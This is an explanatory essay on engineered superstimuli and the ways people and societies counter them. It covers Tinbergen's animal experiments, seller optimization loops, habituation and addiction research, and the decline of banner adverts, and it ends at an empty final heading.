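# How people and societies defend themselves against products engineered to exploit human drives

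## What engineered superstimuli and countermeasures are

People evolved strong drives toward sweetness, fat, sex, company and the chance of a win because, for most of human history, those things were useful and scarce. Biologists use the term superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, for an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing it evolved for. Many modern products act on human drives in this way, and the usual examples are soft drinks, slot machines, cigarettes and social media feeds. A countermeasure is anything a person or an institution does to weaken the pull of such a product, from ignoring an advert to taxing a drink.

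### From gull chicks to soft drinks

The idea comes from experiments on fish and birds. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen worked out what triggers instinctive behaviour by showing animals dummies. In spring, a male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, turns red underneath and drives rivals out of its territory. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described placing models in more than twenty of these territories. The males attacked crude models with a red underside much more fiercely than realistic models without red. A male that had grown up alone and never seen another stickleback reacted the same way, so it had not learned the response.

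Tinbergen called these cues sign stimuli. An animal may see the whole scene, but its innate reaction depends on only a few features, so a fake that copies those features can set off the reaction.

The effects of separate cues also add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a dark, fluttering, nearby model most. Tinbergen found that painting a stiffly gliding white model dark improved it about as much as making it flutter. He drew the animal's internal motivation (m) and each outside cue (e₁, e₂, e₃) as a stacked column, and the animal acts when the column reaches a threshold (T), so that m + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≥ T. A very hungry or lustful animal therefore responds to poorer fakes than a calm one does. He thought cues add up in people too, with the sight of food, lively company and an attractive table each adding to appetite.

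The stickleback tests compared red with no red, so they identify the cue but don't show that exaggerating it strengthens the response. The evidence for exaggeration comes mainly from gulls. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip than at a model of the parent's head, even though the rod looks almost nothing like a gull. The term "supernormal" dates from that work.

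Tinbergen's gull research has a mixed reputation. After *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated his tests of beak colour, a news story in *Nature* likened the original study to an anecdote that had improved with retelling, as quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009). His finding that chicks peck more at a rod than at a model head has held up better. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in thirty seconds, and at a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. They pecked about a quarter more at the rod, which is well short of the helpless compulsion described in popular accounts.

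She also varied the thickness of the rod. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to about 18.6 at both 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Exaggeration works only up to a point, which experimenters have to find by trial. Nobody has settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck guessed that it resembles a parent's bill seen from below. Ross-Smith found little support for this and somewhat more for the idea that chicks hatch with a preference for thin, red, striped things, such as worms, but she could not rule out an accident of the nervous system.

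Some exaggerated signals do not produce a stronger response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback experiment in which barn swallows did not bring more food when they heard the begging calls of cuckoo chicks, and the males brought less. Researchers had expected the calls to make the swallows bring more.

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to humans, arguing that instincts from a world of scarcity now meet a glut of things people manufacture to gratify them. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed animals, pornography, television and diatribes about menacing enemies. The biological concept fits some of these better than others. A soft drink has an obvious natural counterpart in ripe fruit, and a researcher could compare people's responses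 to the two much as Tinbergen compared models. The natural counterpart of a diatribe is much harder to name, and so is the response a researcher would measure.

Barrett also holds that animals encounter superstimuli mostly when experimenters build them, but some also occur in nature. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes young rockfish aggressively pursuing the fluorescent lures of a small jellyfish, a reaction the researchers consider consistent with a supernormal stimulus.

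Barrett's main remedy is recognizing superstimuli. She writes that humans are the one animal that can notice it is sitting on a polka-dotted plaster egg and climb off. But experience can make other animals more discriminating too. Tinbergen's review includes a cichlid species in which males that grew up alone would court a silvery ball, while males that grew up among their own kind courted only live females. Experience did not sharpen their fighting response, however, and both groups attacked crude dummies. In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), Barrett recommends government regulation as well as willpower, particularly where public health is at risk.

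### The optimizer's loop

Many commercial products change when people stop using them, unlike the plaster egg, which stays the same after the bird climbs off. Honey is a strong stimulus, but no one redesigns it when sales drop, so a person who learns to eat it in moderation can rely on that lesson for life. The owner of a social media feed, which is also a strong stimulus, changes it whenever users drift away.

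An optimizer is a company or system that repeatedly tests and changes a product to raise sales, use or spending. It makes two versions, gives them to different customers, measures which group buys or uses more, keeps the winner and starts again from there.

Suppose a video app sends its evening reminder at six o'clock to a random half of its users and at nine to the other half. The nine o'clock group watches 1 percent longer, so the company moves everyone to nine and tests the reminder's wording the following week. Fifty such small changes, each adding 1 percent, would raise viewing by about 64 percent if the gains compounded. These figures are invented, and an actual company would get less because real gains overlap and fade.

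Nobody at the company needs to know why nine o'clock works better, just as Tinbergen did not need to know why chicks like a red rod with white rings. The loop finds the same kind of peak that Ross-Smith found with her rods of different thickness, and it can do so for thousands of features at once. A test in an app can finish within days. The makers of cigarettes and slot machines went through the same steps more slowly, and a drinks company may need months to try a new recipe.

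The fact that a company tests its product does not prove that the product is harmful. Viewing time rises when an app offers better videos, and also when its reminders reach people who are too tired to put the phone down. Only the reminders are an exploit, meaning a product feature that works by triggering a drive or bias against the person's own considered interest. A company that measures only viewing time cannot tell the two apart and will keep both.

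The loop also continues after people start to defend themselves. If many users switch off reminders, viewing falls, and the company uses its next tests to find changes that raise it again. This can happen even if the company does not intend to defeat the users' defence.

### Where countermeasures act, and how fast

Tinbergen's column gives a first way of sorting countermeasures. Some weaken a cue, and others lower the motivation underneath it. But unlike a pecking chick, a person can feel the full pull of a product and still not buy it because it costs too much, the shop won't sell it to them or their friends would disapprove. The table therefore lists eight places where a countermeasure can act. The speeds it gives are approximate.

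| Where it acts | What changes | Example | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | The response weakens with harmless repetition (habituation) | A reader stops noticing banner adverts | Seconds to weeks |
| Knowledge | The person recognizes the tactic and knows how to respond (persuasion knowledge) | A school lesson on advertising | Minutes for one person, years for a population |
| Advance arrangements | The person restricts their own later choices (a commitment device) | A gambler asks casinos to bar them for a year (self-exclusion) | Minutes to set up, months or years in force |
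| The drive itself | The wanting weakens | A GLP-1 drug, which mimics a gut hormone, reduces appetite | Weeks to months |
| Social norms | Other people's approval shifts | Smoking at a dinner table becomes rude | Years to decades |
| Price | The product costs more | A tax on sugary drinks | Years to pass, weeks to months to work |
| Product design | The law limits how the product may work (a product-design rule) | A maximum stake on a slot machine | Years to pass, works from the first day |
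| Access | The law limits who may buy, or where and when | A minimum age | Years to pass, then as fast as officials enforce it |

The last column combines the time a countermeasure takes to arrive with the time it then takes to work. Habituation begins immediately, without a vote or a budget, but each person has to go through it separately. A tax may take ten years of debate to pass and then change the price of the taxed product across the country at once.

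How quickly a countermeasure works matters relative to how quickly the seller can change the product. A parliament that spends four years writing a rule against one app feature may finish long after the app has replaced that feature with a better one. A tax is harder to outpace because it applies to whatever version the company sells. The company can still respond with reformulation, which means changing the recipe or design, often to escape a tax or rule. Sometimes the government wants this, since a less sugary drink does less harm even if people buy just as many bottles.

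### How researchers tell whether a countermeasure works

Prevalence, a common measurement, is the share of a population that does something, or has some condition, at a given time. If 200 of 1,000 adults smoke, prevalence is 20 percent. A drop to 15 percent is a fall of five percentage points, or of a quarter, and writers who want the drop to look larger report the second figure. Prevalence can fall because users quit, fewer people start, or users die, so identifying the cause takes further data.

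Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 percent. The closer the number is to zero, the less buyers react to price. A tax does not reduce purchases through price if the seller absorbs it instead of raising the shelf price.

Randomized trials usually give the strongest evidence about cause. Researchers assign people by chance to a countermeasure or a comparison group, so that the groups differ only by luck in everything else. Ross-Smith similarly rolled a die to decide the order in which each chick saw the models. Chicks pecked less at the third model they saw than at the first, whatever it was, so the rod would have looked weaker than it is if it had always come last. Trials in this field are often short, however, and researchers can hardly assign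 a social norm at random.

To estimate a law's effect, researchers mostly compare how behaviour changed in places with the law and places without it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a city taxes soft drinks and average consumption there falls from 30 litres a year to 24, while in a similar city without the tax it falls from 28 to 26. The estimated effect of the tax is a fall of four litres, the six-litre fall in the taxed city minus the two-litre fall in the other. The subtraction removes trends common to both cities, such as a general turn away from sugar. The method assumes that consumption in the two cities would have moved in parallel without the tax. Researchers can check whether it did so before the tax, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The estimate also goes wrong if people drive to the next town for their drinks.

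A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It helps when each study is too small to settle the question alone. It cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, and it overstates the effect if researchers publish their successes but not their failures.

A countermeasure succeeds if harm or use falls and stays down after the seller has responded. A drop in the month after a rule or a new tool arrives isn't enough, because the seller has not yet had time to adjust. Nor is a drop in the use of one product enough if people spend the same hours or money on a close substitute. Judging success may take some months for an app and several years for a drink or a cigarette. Most trials are poor at this because they involve too few customers for a company to notice, let alone redesign its product. A modest fall that persists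 through five years of before-and-after data is therefore better evidence of success than a large one at the end of a six-week trial.

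## Four views of how well people and societies adapt

Writers on advertising, addiction, public health and economics hold four broad views on how well people cope with products that exploit their drives. Some expect people to learn, so that a trick becomes less effective as more of them encounter it. Others doubt that learning is enough, but think people will restrain themselves if they have the tools. Many public health researchers put their trust in rules that cover a whole population, and a more pessimistic group thinks sellers will find ways around learning, self-restraint and rules alike. Most of these writers were not answering one another, and several would accept parts of more than one view.

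### People learn, and alarms fade

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about advertisers' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They proposed that people build up and use this knowledge, and that a seller's attempts at persuasion also shape what customers think of the seller. For example, someone who has seen the same furniture shop hold three "final" closing-down sales may recognize the tactic and trust the shop less. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the model with inspiring studies in advertising and many other fields.

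If the knowledge works, it has advantages over laws. People can use it without waiting for a parliament to act, parents can teach it to their children, and it can apply to more than one product. A person who has seen through a fake deadline in a shop may recognize one on a hotel website.

The other half of the optimistic case comes from the history of alarms about new products. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, opens with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Preston likened their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, so radio had entered nearly every home within a generation. Most parents today would be pleased to find a child absorbed in a radio play. Critics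 made similar complaints about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about comic books, television and video games. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* traces such complaints back to Socrates, who thought writing would make learners forgetful, and reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young.

Some psychologists conclude from this record that fears about new technologies rarely come true (Smiley, 2022). *Avoiding Irrelevance* goes further and claims that once most people have adopted a technology, the early concerns about it prove exaggerated and then wrong.

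Orben describes a four-stage cycle in how politicians and researchers respond to panics over new technologies, without claiming that the technologies are safe. First, the public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians then gain credit by sharing the worry and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions about whether the new one as a whole harms all children. Before they have a usable answer, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it. Evidence did not calm people down in any of her cases.

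She therefore wants faster research, along with early policies that researchers monitor and correct, because a technology becomes slow and expensive to change once daily life depends on it. She also thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful one. When alarm about a product fades, that alone doesn't show whether people have adapted to it, it never did much harm, or people have stopped noticing the harm.

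### People know their weaknesses and will bind themselves

Many people who order dessert on a diet know they are breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had earlier worked on how countries make threats and promises believable, became interested in how people make believable commitments to themselves. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) collected their methods. People put the alarm clock across the room, set their watches ahead, or give a trusted friend authority over their calories or cigarettes. In extreme cases, some had a doctor wire their jaws shut. One corporate dining room took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 in the morning, soon after breakfast, when food tempted people least, and served them only what they had ordered.

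He thought such people behave as if they were two selves, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. In a passage from 1978 that Stafforini reproduces, he added that the sensible self may be in charge most of the time, but the other can ruin the plan by taking over only occasionally. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) pointed out that the two can't bargain with each other because they are never present at the same time.

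Behavioural economists model this reversal with hyperbolic discounting. The present value V of a reward of size A that arrives after D days is V = A / (1 + kD), where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, a dessert is worth 10, and skipping it brings satisfaction worth 15 the next day. A week beforehand the dessert is worth 10/8, or 1.25, and skipping it is worth 15/9, or about 1.67, so the person plans to skip it. One day beforehand each is worth 5. At the table the dessert is worth 10 and skipping it only 7.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how the dining room's rule could work, by moving the decision to a time when the person still preferred the better choice.

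In a passage quoted in *Making deals with oneself (2008)*, Schelling wrote that if people could reliably do what they had resolved in their serious moments, the gain would match that from solving all the familiar problems of consumer ignorance and household budgeting. On this view, people fall short mainly because their tools are poor. Postrel, in *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions*, explains the New Year's resolution as a penalty people create for themselves, since someone who breaks a diet also loses their confidence and the whole year's good start. The law offers little that is stronger. The Partisan Review critic noted that people who overeat cannot commit themselves to a "fat farm" that will hold them against their later wishes.

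Economists took up the search for better tools in the 2000s. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) quotes a founding paper in which Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued that people make some choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. So a policy can help people reach their own goals without taking any option away. In one well-known scheme, workers start with a low pension contribution that climbs as their pay rises, so they never have to give up money they are already used to spending. If people do want to restrain themselves, they should be willing to use a scheme like this, a good app blocker, or a gambling ban they request themselves.

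### Only rules for everyone work

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose thought that researchers who study individuals could miss the main cause of a problem. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, Rose (1985) distinguished why one person falls ill and another does not from why a population has as much illness as it has. If every adult in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking and would conclude that the disease came from inherited weakness. They could discover the real cause only by comparing that country with one where people smoke less. Similarly, a study of heavy and light users of a feed that everyone has may reveal who is susceptible but little about what the feed does to everyone.

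The two questions lead to different remedies. A doctor can look for the people at highest risk and treat them, which Rose's 1992 book *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* calls a "targeted rescue operation", or a government can lower everyone's risk. Rose preferred the second mainly because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk, a reason repeated in course material from NextGenU. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a 10 percent risk of some harm and the other 900 have a 2 percent risk, the first group produces 10 cases and the second 18. Fully protecting the high-risk group would prevent 10 of the 28 cases, while halving everyone's risk would prevent 14. Rose didn't think the two approaches usually compete, but he wanted health officials to first control the causes that act on whole populations.

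In his 1992 book, he also explains why he did not expect individuals to do this for themselves. The personal benefit of a healthier habit is small and distant, and a person's health next year will probably be much the same whether or not they take the advice. Most people therefore have little motive to make a change that would do a great deal of good if everyone made it. He thought the obstacles to prevention were largely economic, industrial and political.

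Chater and Loewenstein reached a similar position after spending much of their careers designing ways to help individuals choose better, which they call working in the i-frame. They now think behavioural scientists should give priority to the s-frame, the system of rules and institutions in which people choose. One reason is that the individual measures have achieved little. They cite an analysis of 126 randomized trials run by two large American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to letters, forms and default options. The trials covered 23 million people and moved behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for the nudges in academic journals. Selective publication accounted for about 70 percent of the gap.

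They also argue from history. If weak self-control caused obesity, self-control would have to vary across decades and countries as obesity does, and they know of no evidence that it does. People who migrate, however, often take on the obesity pattern of the place they move to. They make the same case about pensions. Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States, but it then required employers and workers to contribute and blocked nearly all early withdrawals, and it is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. By their account, the gentler American schemes, including the rising contributions, have left retirement saving stagnant.

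Chater and Loewenstein's evidence that rules work includes San Jose, California, where a ban on plastic bags cut the number in storm drains by 89 percent. They also note that food companies tell the public that weight is a matter of personal responsibility while spending money on lobbying over laws and regulations, and they infer that the companies know rules have more effect. They add that softer measures can do harm. In one experiment, people who merely heard about a green-energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge that many system-wide policies miss their aim and some backfire.

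### Sellers adapt faster than their targets

In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2010) focuses on how quickly products become more addictive. He observes that spirits, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated versions of something milder. Engineers concentrate what people want by the same process that produces cures for disease, and he doubts that anyone could slow the harmful half without slowing the good. Societies do form protective customs, which he calls "antibodies". Within about twenty years, he writes, smoking went from something film stars did in publicity pictures to something small groups of addicts do outside office doors, but that change came roughly 100 years after cigarettes spread.

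Graham's worry can be put as multiplication. The number of products against which a society has no working customs equals the rate at which new ones appear times the years a custom takes to form. If one appears every ten years and each custom takes 100 years, the society lacks customs for ten products at any time. If one appears every two years, that number rises to fifty unless customs also form five times faster. These figures are illustrative, and Graham measures neither rate. He expects that anyone who wants to live well will have to work out their own defences and will look eccentric for it. He adds that existing products change too. He had avoided most addictions, but he got addicted to the Internet because it became addictive while he was already using it.

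The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller explain why sellers would keep exploiting human drives even if most of them were decent people. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman told him that psychologists see humans as machines prone to error, while economists start from equilibrium, in which someone always takes a profit that others have missed. Together, the two ideas imply that if sellers can profit from a human error, one of them will find it.

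In *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an excerpt from their book *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller define phishing as getting people to do what serves the "phisherman" and not themselves. They call the person who takes the bait a phool. A manager who declines to exploit customers' weaknesses tends to lose the job to someone with fewer scruples, so even firms with real integrity usually have to join in to survive. Econlib's review *Phools and Their Money* quotes a passage in which they say that if the founders of Cinnabon, the cinnamon-roll chain, hadn't had the idea, someone else would have had a similar one sooner or later. The reviewer also recalls the crude spam emails of the 1990s, which annoyed most men who received them but presumably kept coming because a few bought, so a seller can profit from a trick even when nearly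 everyone sees through it.

Akerlof and Shiller's main case is slot machines. In the 1890s the name covered any coin-operated machine, including those that sold chewing gum and opera glasses. Gambling versions appeared around 1893, and by 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported crowds around them from morning to night in almost every saloon. Regulators then outlawed or restricted them, but computers later let manufacturers build more absorbing ones. Akerlof and Shiller describe Mollie, a Las Vegas hotel worker who knew she would lose every time but played until her money was gone.

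Both arguments leave room for defence. Akerlof and Shiller credit regulators with driving early slot machines out of ordinary life, and social disapproval with cutting the share of Americans who smoke by more than half. Graham trusts the law less. He thinks that smoking laws could pass only because customs had already changed, and that bans often do more harm than good.

### Where the views part

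The four views lead to different expectations on five questions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

1. Does exposure protect people? Those who trust learning expect a trick to weaken each time people meet it. Graham's experience with the Internet suggests that years of use give little protection if the product keeps improving. The answer may also depend on the product, since a person can tire of a jingle and still come to need more nicotine.

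2. Does knowledge protect people? Friestad and Wright describe knowledge of tactics as something people use to cope. Mollie understood the machine and played anyway. A useful study therefore has to measure what people do after they recognize a trick, as well as whether they recognize it.

3. Does self-restraint reach the people who need it? Schelling's examples are of people who had already decided to fight their own habits. Rose would expect most people to have too little motive to begin. Even a tool that works for everyone who adopts it will do little if the heaviest users never adopt it, or switch it off on a bad evening.

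4. Do rules survive the seller's response? Chater and Loewenstein can point to the bag ban, but they also report that ten American states have forbidden their cities to pass one, after heavy lobbying. Companies can thus fight a rule before it passes, as well as answer it afterwards with reformulation.

5. How long does the response take? Orben thinks research runs too slowly to guide policy while a technology is still new, and Graham puts the delay for cigarettes at about a century. A defence that arrives in the end may still come too late for two or three generations of users.

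## Does repeated exposure protect people? Habituation, tolerance and ignored advertising

Repeated exposure can lead to habituation, which protects people from engineered products with little effort on their part. It can also produce tolerance, in which people need more of something to get the same effect, or sensitization, in which a response grows stronger over time. The outcome depends on the product, the person, and how often the seller changes what it sells.

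### How a response fades

In an example from *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, a cat turns its head towards a ringing bell, but turns less and less as the bell keeps ringing. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more, which psychologists call dishabituation. Tired ears or muscles can't explain this pattern. Recordings from the first relay in the brain's hearing pathway show the same electrical activity as at the start, so the cat still hears the bell but has stopped reacting to it.

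In 1966 Thompson and Spencer described nine regularities of habituation, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* sets out for students. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) revised the list and added a tenth, that some of the decline in response can last for days or weeks after the session. The response to a repeated stimulus, such as a ringing bell, usually falls fast at first and then levels off. If each ring removed a quarter of the remaining response, a response of 100 would drop to 75, then 56, then 42. During a pause the response recovers, at least in part, but it fades faster when the ringing resumes. More frequent ringing makes the response fade faster and also recover faster afterwards.

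Responses to weak stimuli fade fastest, and the response to a very strong one may not fade at all. People may therefore struggle to get used to a superstimulus, which sells because it is strong. The decline also spreads to similar stimuli, but less so the more they differ. A cat that ignores one bell will probably ignore a slightly lower bell but still look up at a whistle.

Most of this research concerned reflexes, in which the stimulus comes before the behaviour. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) applied the list to rewards, which come after the behaviour. They place rewards on a scale from trivial sensations to food and water. Their test animals would work to switch on a light, but they soon lost interest, and they worked less when the light came more often. In studies with food and water, animals work harder when rewards come more often.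 Lloyd and colleagues think the results differ because the light's appeal fades quickly and the appeal of food fades slowly.

They also argue that stimulant drugs, in which they include nicotine, slow habituation by raising dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. If they are right, nicotine would make smokers tire more slowly of the taste and ritual of a cigarette.

### When repetition raises use

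Tolerance also involves a weaker response, but people react by using more. If a glass of wine has half the effect it once had, a drinker who wants the old effect needs two. Someone who has habituated to a jingle has no such reason to seek it out.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024) find little evidence that drug users usually enjoy the drug less over time. This challenges a common explanation of addiction, that pleasure fades and people take larger doses to regain it. They point out that people may also raise their doses because they have grown used to the unpleasant effects.

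Robinson and Berridge's theory, first published in 1993, separates wanting from liking. In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, yet they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but is not needed for liking. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use with gaps in between makes this dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls.

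Two human studies in their review illustrate the difference between wanting a drug and liking it. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In a laboratory study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

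| Process | What repetition changes | Expected use over time | After a long break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to the stimulus weakens | Falls | The response partly recovers |
| Tolerance | The same amount has less effect | Rises, if people make up for the lost effect | Tolerance fades within days or weeks |
| Sensitization | Cues set off stronger wanting, without more liking | Rises in vulnerable people, in bursts | Wanting can persist for months or years |

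All three can occur in the same person. According to Robinson and Berridge, heavy use can produce enough tolerance to hide sensitization for a few weeks after someone stops. The sensitization then returns at full strength, so someone who feels cured after a month away from a drug may still react strongly to the sight of it.

Robinson and Berridge think most drug users never become sensitized, and they report that only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. Figures for average use can therefore hide a minority who want the product more each year among a majority who lose interest.

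Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory for drugs and only later extended it to gambling and food. Much of the support for that extension comes from brain scans in which compulsive gamblers react more strongly to gambling cues than other people do, but such comparisons can't show whether gambling caused the difference. Better evidence of cause comes from Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45 percent of them may develop strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

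The uncertainty of gambling rewards may also work against habituation. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats were more attracted to a cue that predicted food half the time than to one that predicted it every time. A slot machine that paid out a small, fixed sum on every pull would probably bore people as quickly as the light bored Lloyd's animals.

### Why variety keeps people eating

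Food is a strong reward, but people can still tire of it. In one experiment, 32 women, half of them obese, ate macaroni and cheese five times, either daily or weekly. Those who ate it daily habituated faster and ate fewer calories, whether or not they were obese. The weekly group showed no lasting habituation, presumably because a week was long enough for the appeal to recover.

Epstein, Fletcher and colleagues (2013), in *Food characteristics, long-term habituation and energy intake*, gave 31 overweight children a laboratory meal every day for a week. Some ate the same macaroni and cheese each time, some ate different types of macaroni and cheese, and the rest ate a variety of high-calorie foods. On days one and five everyone had the same macaroni and cheese so the researchers could compare the groups. By day five the children who had eaten only macaroni and cheese, whether one type or several,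 were eating less, and those who had eaten a variety of foods were eating more. The results were similar in a four-week trial in the homes of 30 children.

A new type of macaroni was evidently too similar to the old one to restore the children's appetite, so a seller who wants to overcome habituation has to change the product more than that. Distraction may also restore appetite. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study in which watching television during a meal reversed habituation and increased food intake, much as the mouse restored the cat's response to the bell.

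These experiments were small, but their results agree with the wider literature. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies and found that greater variety raised intake by 0.405 standard deviations. If intake follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people given the less varied meal would eat less than the average person given the more varied one. The 0.405 figure is a rough guide to the size of the effect, because results differed widely for reasons the researchers couldn't identify and most of the studies were open to bias.

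A rich and varied diet can keep its appeal for months in rats. In *Altered Feeding Patterns in Rats Exposed to a Palatable Cafeteria Diet*, Martire, Holmes and colleagues (2013) fed rats an energy-rich "cafeteria" diet for 16 weeks, and they consistently consumed twice as much energy as rats on ordinary chow. The diet was both tastier and more varied than chow, so the experiment can't separate the effects of taste and variety.

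Some people may also habituate less than others. Temple, Bulkley and colleagues (2009), in *Differential effects of daily snack food intake on the reinforcing value*, followed up an earlier finding that non-obese adults became less motivated to obtain a snack after eating it daily for 14 days. Temple told HealthDay that nobody should assume the same would happen in obese women. *Oscillatory Correlates of Habituation* (2026) describes slower habituation to repeated food cues in overweight people, especially children. If slow habituation leads people to eat more, the people most at risk of overeating get the least protection from repeated exposure.

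### The fall of the banner advert

Advertising seems to offer the clearest case of a whole population learning to ignore something. On 27 October 1994 HotWired, the online offshoot of *Wired* magazine, ran the first clickable banner adverts, and 44 percent of the people who saw AT&T's advert are supposed to have clicked on it. Bdaily's *Banner 2.0* (2023) repeats the figure, adds that the rate held for over four months, and puts the fall in click rates since then at about 99 percent.

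The 44 percent figure has a weaker basis than its fame suggests. Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born* traces it to G.M. O'Connell, founder of Modem Media, the agency that made the advert. He gave it as the initial rate, though HotWired was selling three-month placements. There was no software to count views, so agency staff went through the websites' log files by hand. HotWired's chief executive at the time remembered that few people saw the advert but couldn't recall how many.

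Guinness World Records' *First banner ad* counts 14 banners on the site that day, and CBS News' *The First Banner Ads, Fifteen Years Later* (2009) reports a rate of 78 percent, given by an advertising executive who had worked on one of the first campaigns. The early rates were clearly high, but nobody can now say exactly how high they were or how long they stayed that way.

By 2011 and 2012 the average click rate had fallen to 0.1 percent, or one click per thousand views, according to industry figures in Infolinks' *Beating Banner Blindness* (2014). Habituation can't account for all of the fall. Most web users in 1994 were artists, academics and technologists looking for anything new, and AT&T's banner took them to a tour of the world's museums. Later users saw far more adverts and had other things to do. Industry averages also can't measure wear-out, the decline in response when the same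 people see the same advert repeatedly, because that requires following individual viewers.

A low click rate also doesn't prove that adverts have no effect. Usability News cites a 1999 test in which 40 percent of people remembered an online banner immediately afterwards, compared with 41 percent for a thirty-second television commercial. Advertisers also kept paying for banners, and eighteen years after the first one, Digiday put the American banner business at $13 billion a year.

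This inattention is usually called banner blindness. Benway and Lane reported it in 1998, and *Banner blindness*, Benway's longer account, describes a series of experiments in which people searched web pages for specific items. They often missed items placed behind large, distinctive banners. Moving the banner higher up the page, away from the other links, made it easier to miss, and animation didn't help. People also missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like adverts, but a link in the main list drew more clicks when it had a brightly coloured background.

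People tiring of a flashy picture would not explain that pattern well. Norman (1999), in *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design*, proposed that web users learn where links normally appear and search only there. He called this an untested theory. If he is right, past experience still protects people from adverts, but by teaching them the layout of a page. Advertisers can then get around that protection by placing adverts where people look.

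### How sellers win attention back

Suppose an advert draws 100 clicks on its first showing and a quarter fewer each time the same audience sees it again. Ten showings would draw about 377 clicks in total. Five different adverts, shown twice each, would draw 875 if people responded to each advert as new. A social media feed can go further, because it never has to repeat an item.

Infolinks, which sells online advertising, ran its own eye-tracking study, concluded that banner blindness is real and recommended innovation in advertising as the solution. Food companies also use novelty. *Does food marketing need to make us fat?* describes how changing the colours in an assortment, or just rearranging it, makes it seem more varied and leads people to take more, even when the food itself is almost unchanged.

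Personalization also helps sellers hold people's attention. ClickZ's *Research* reports an eye-tracking study in which users were especially likely to skip adverts unrelated to what they were reading. A company that knows a person's interests can avoid that mismatch. It can also see which kinds of item the person has begun to scroll past and show something else.

People may learn to ignore an advertisement in one place and still respond to it in another. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting where it occurred. In that case, years of ignoring banners on news sites would do little to protect someone who sees the same offer in a game or a friend's video.

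Changing the format of adverts doesn't always stop people from ignoring them. When advertisers turned to plain text, users learned to overlook that too. *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that users missed information in text adverts more often on the right of the page than at the top. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014) warn designers in *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* that breaking the usual layout to attract attention may make users even more likely to miss the advert.

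A trick weakens as people meet it again, at least when it is mild and keeps the same form. There is less support for the claim that a population becomes harder to exploit over time. A person can habituate to a thousand adverts without becoming any less responsive to the next new kind. Resistance to new kinds would have to come from what Friestad and Wright call persuasion knowledge, people's understanding of how persuasion works.

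### Warnings fade too

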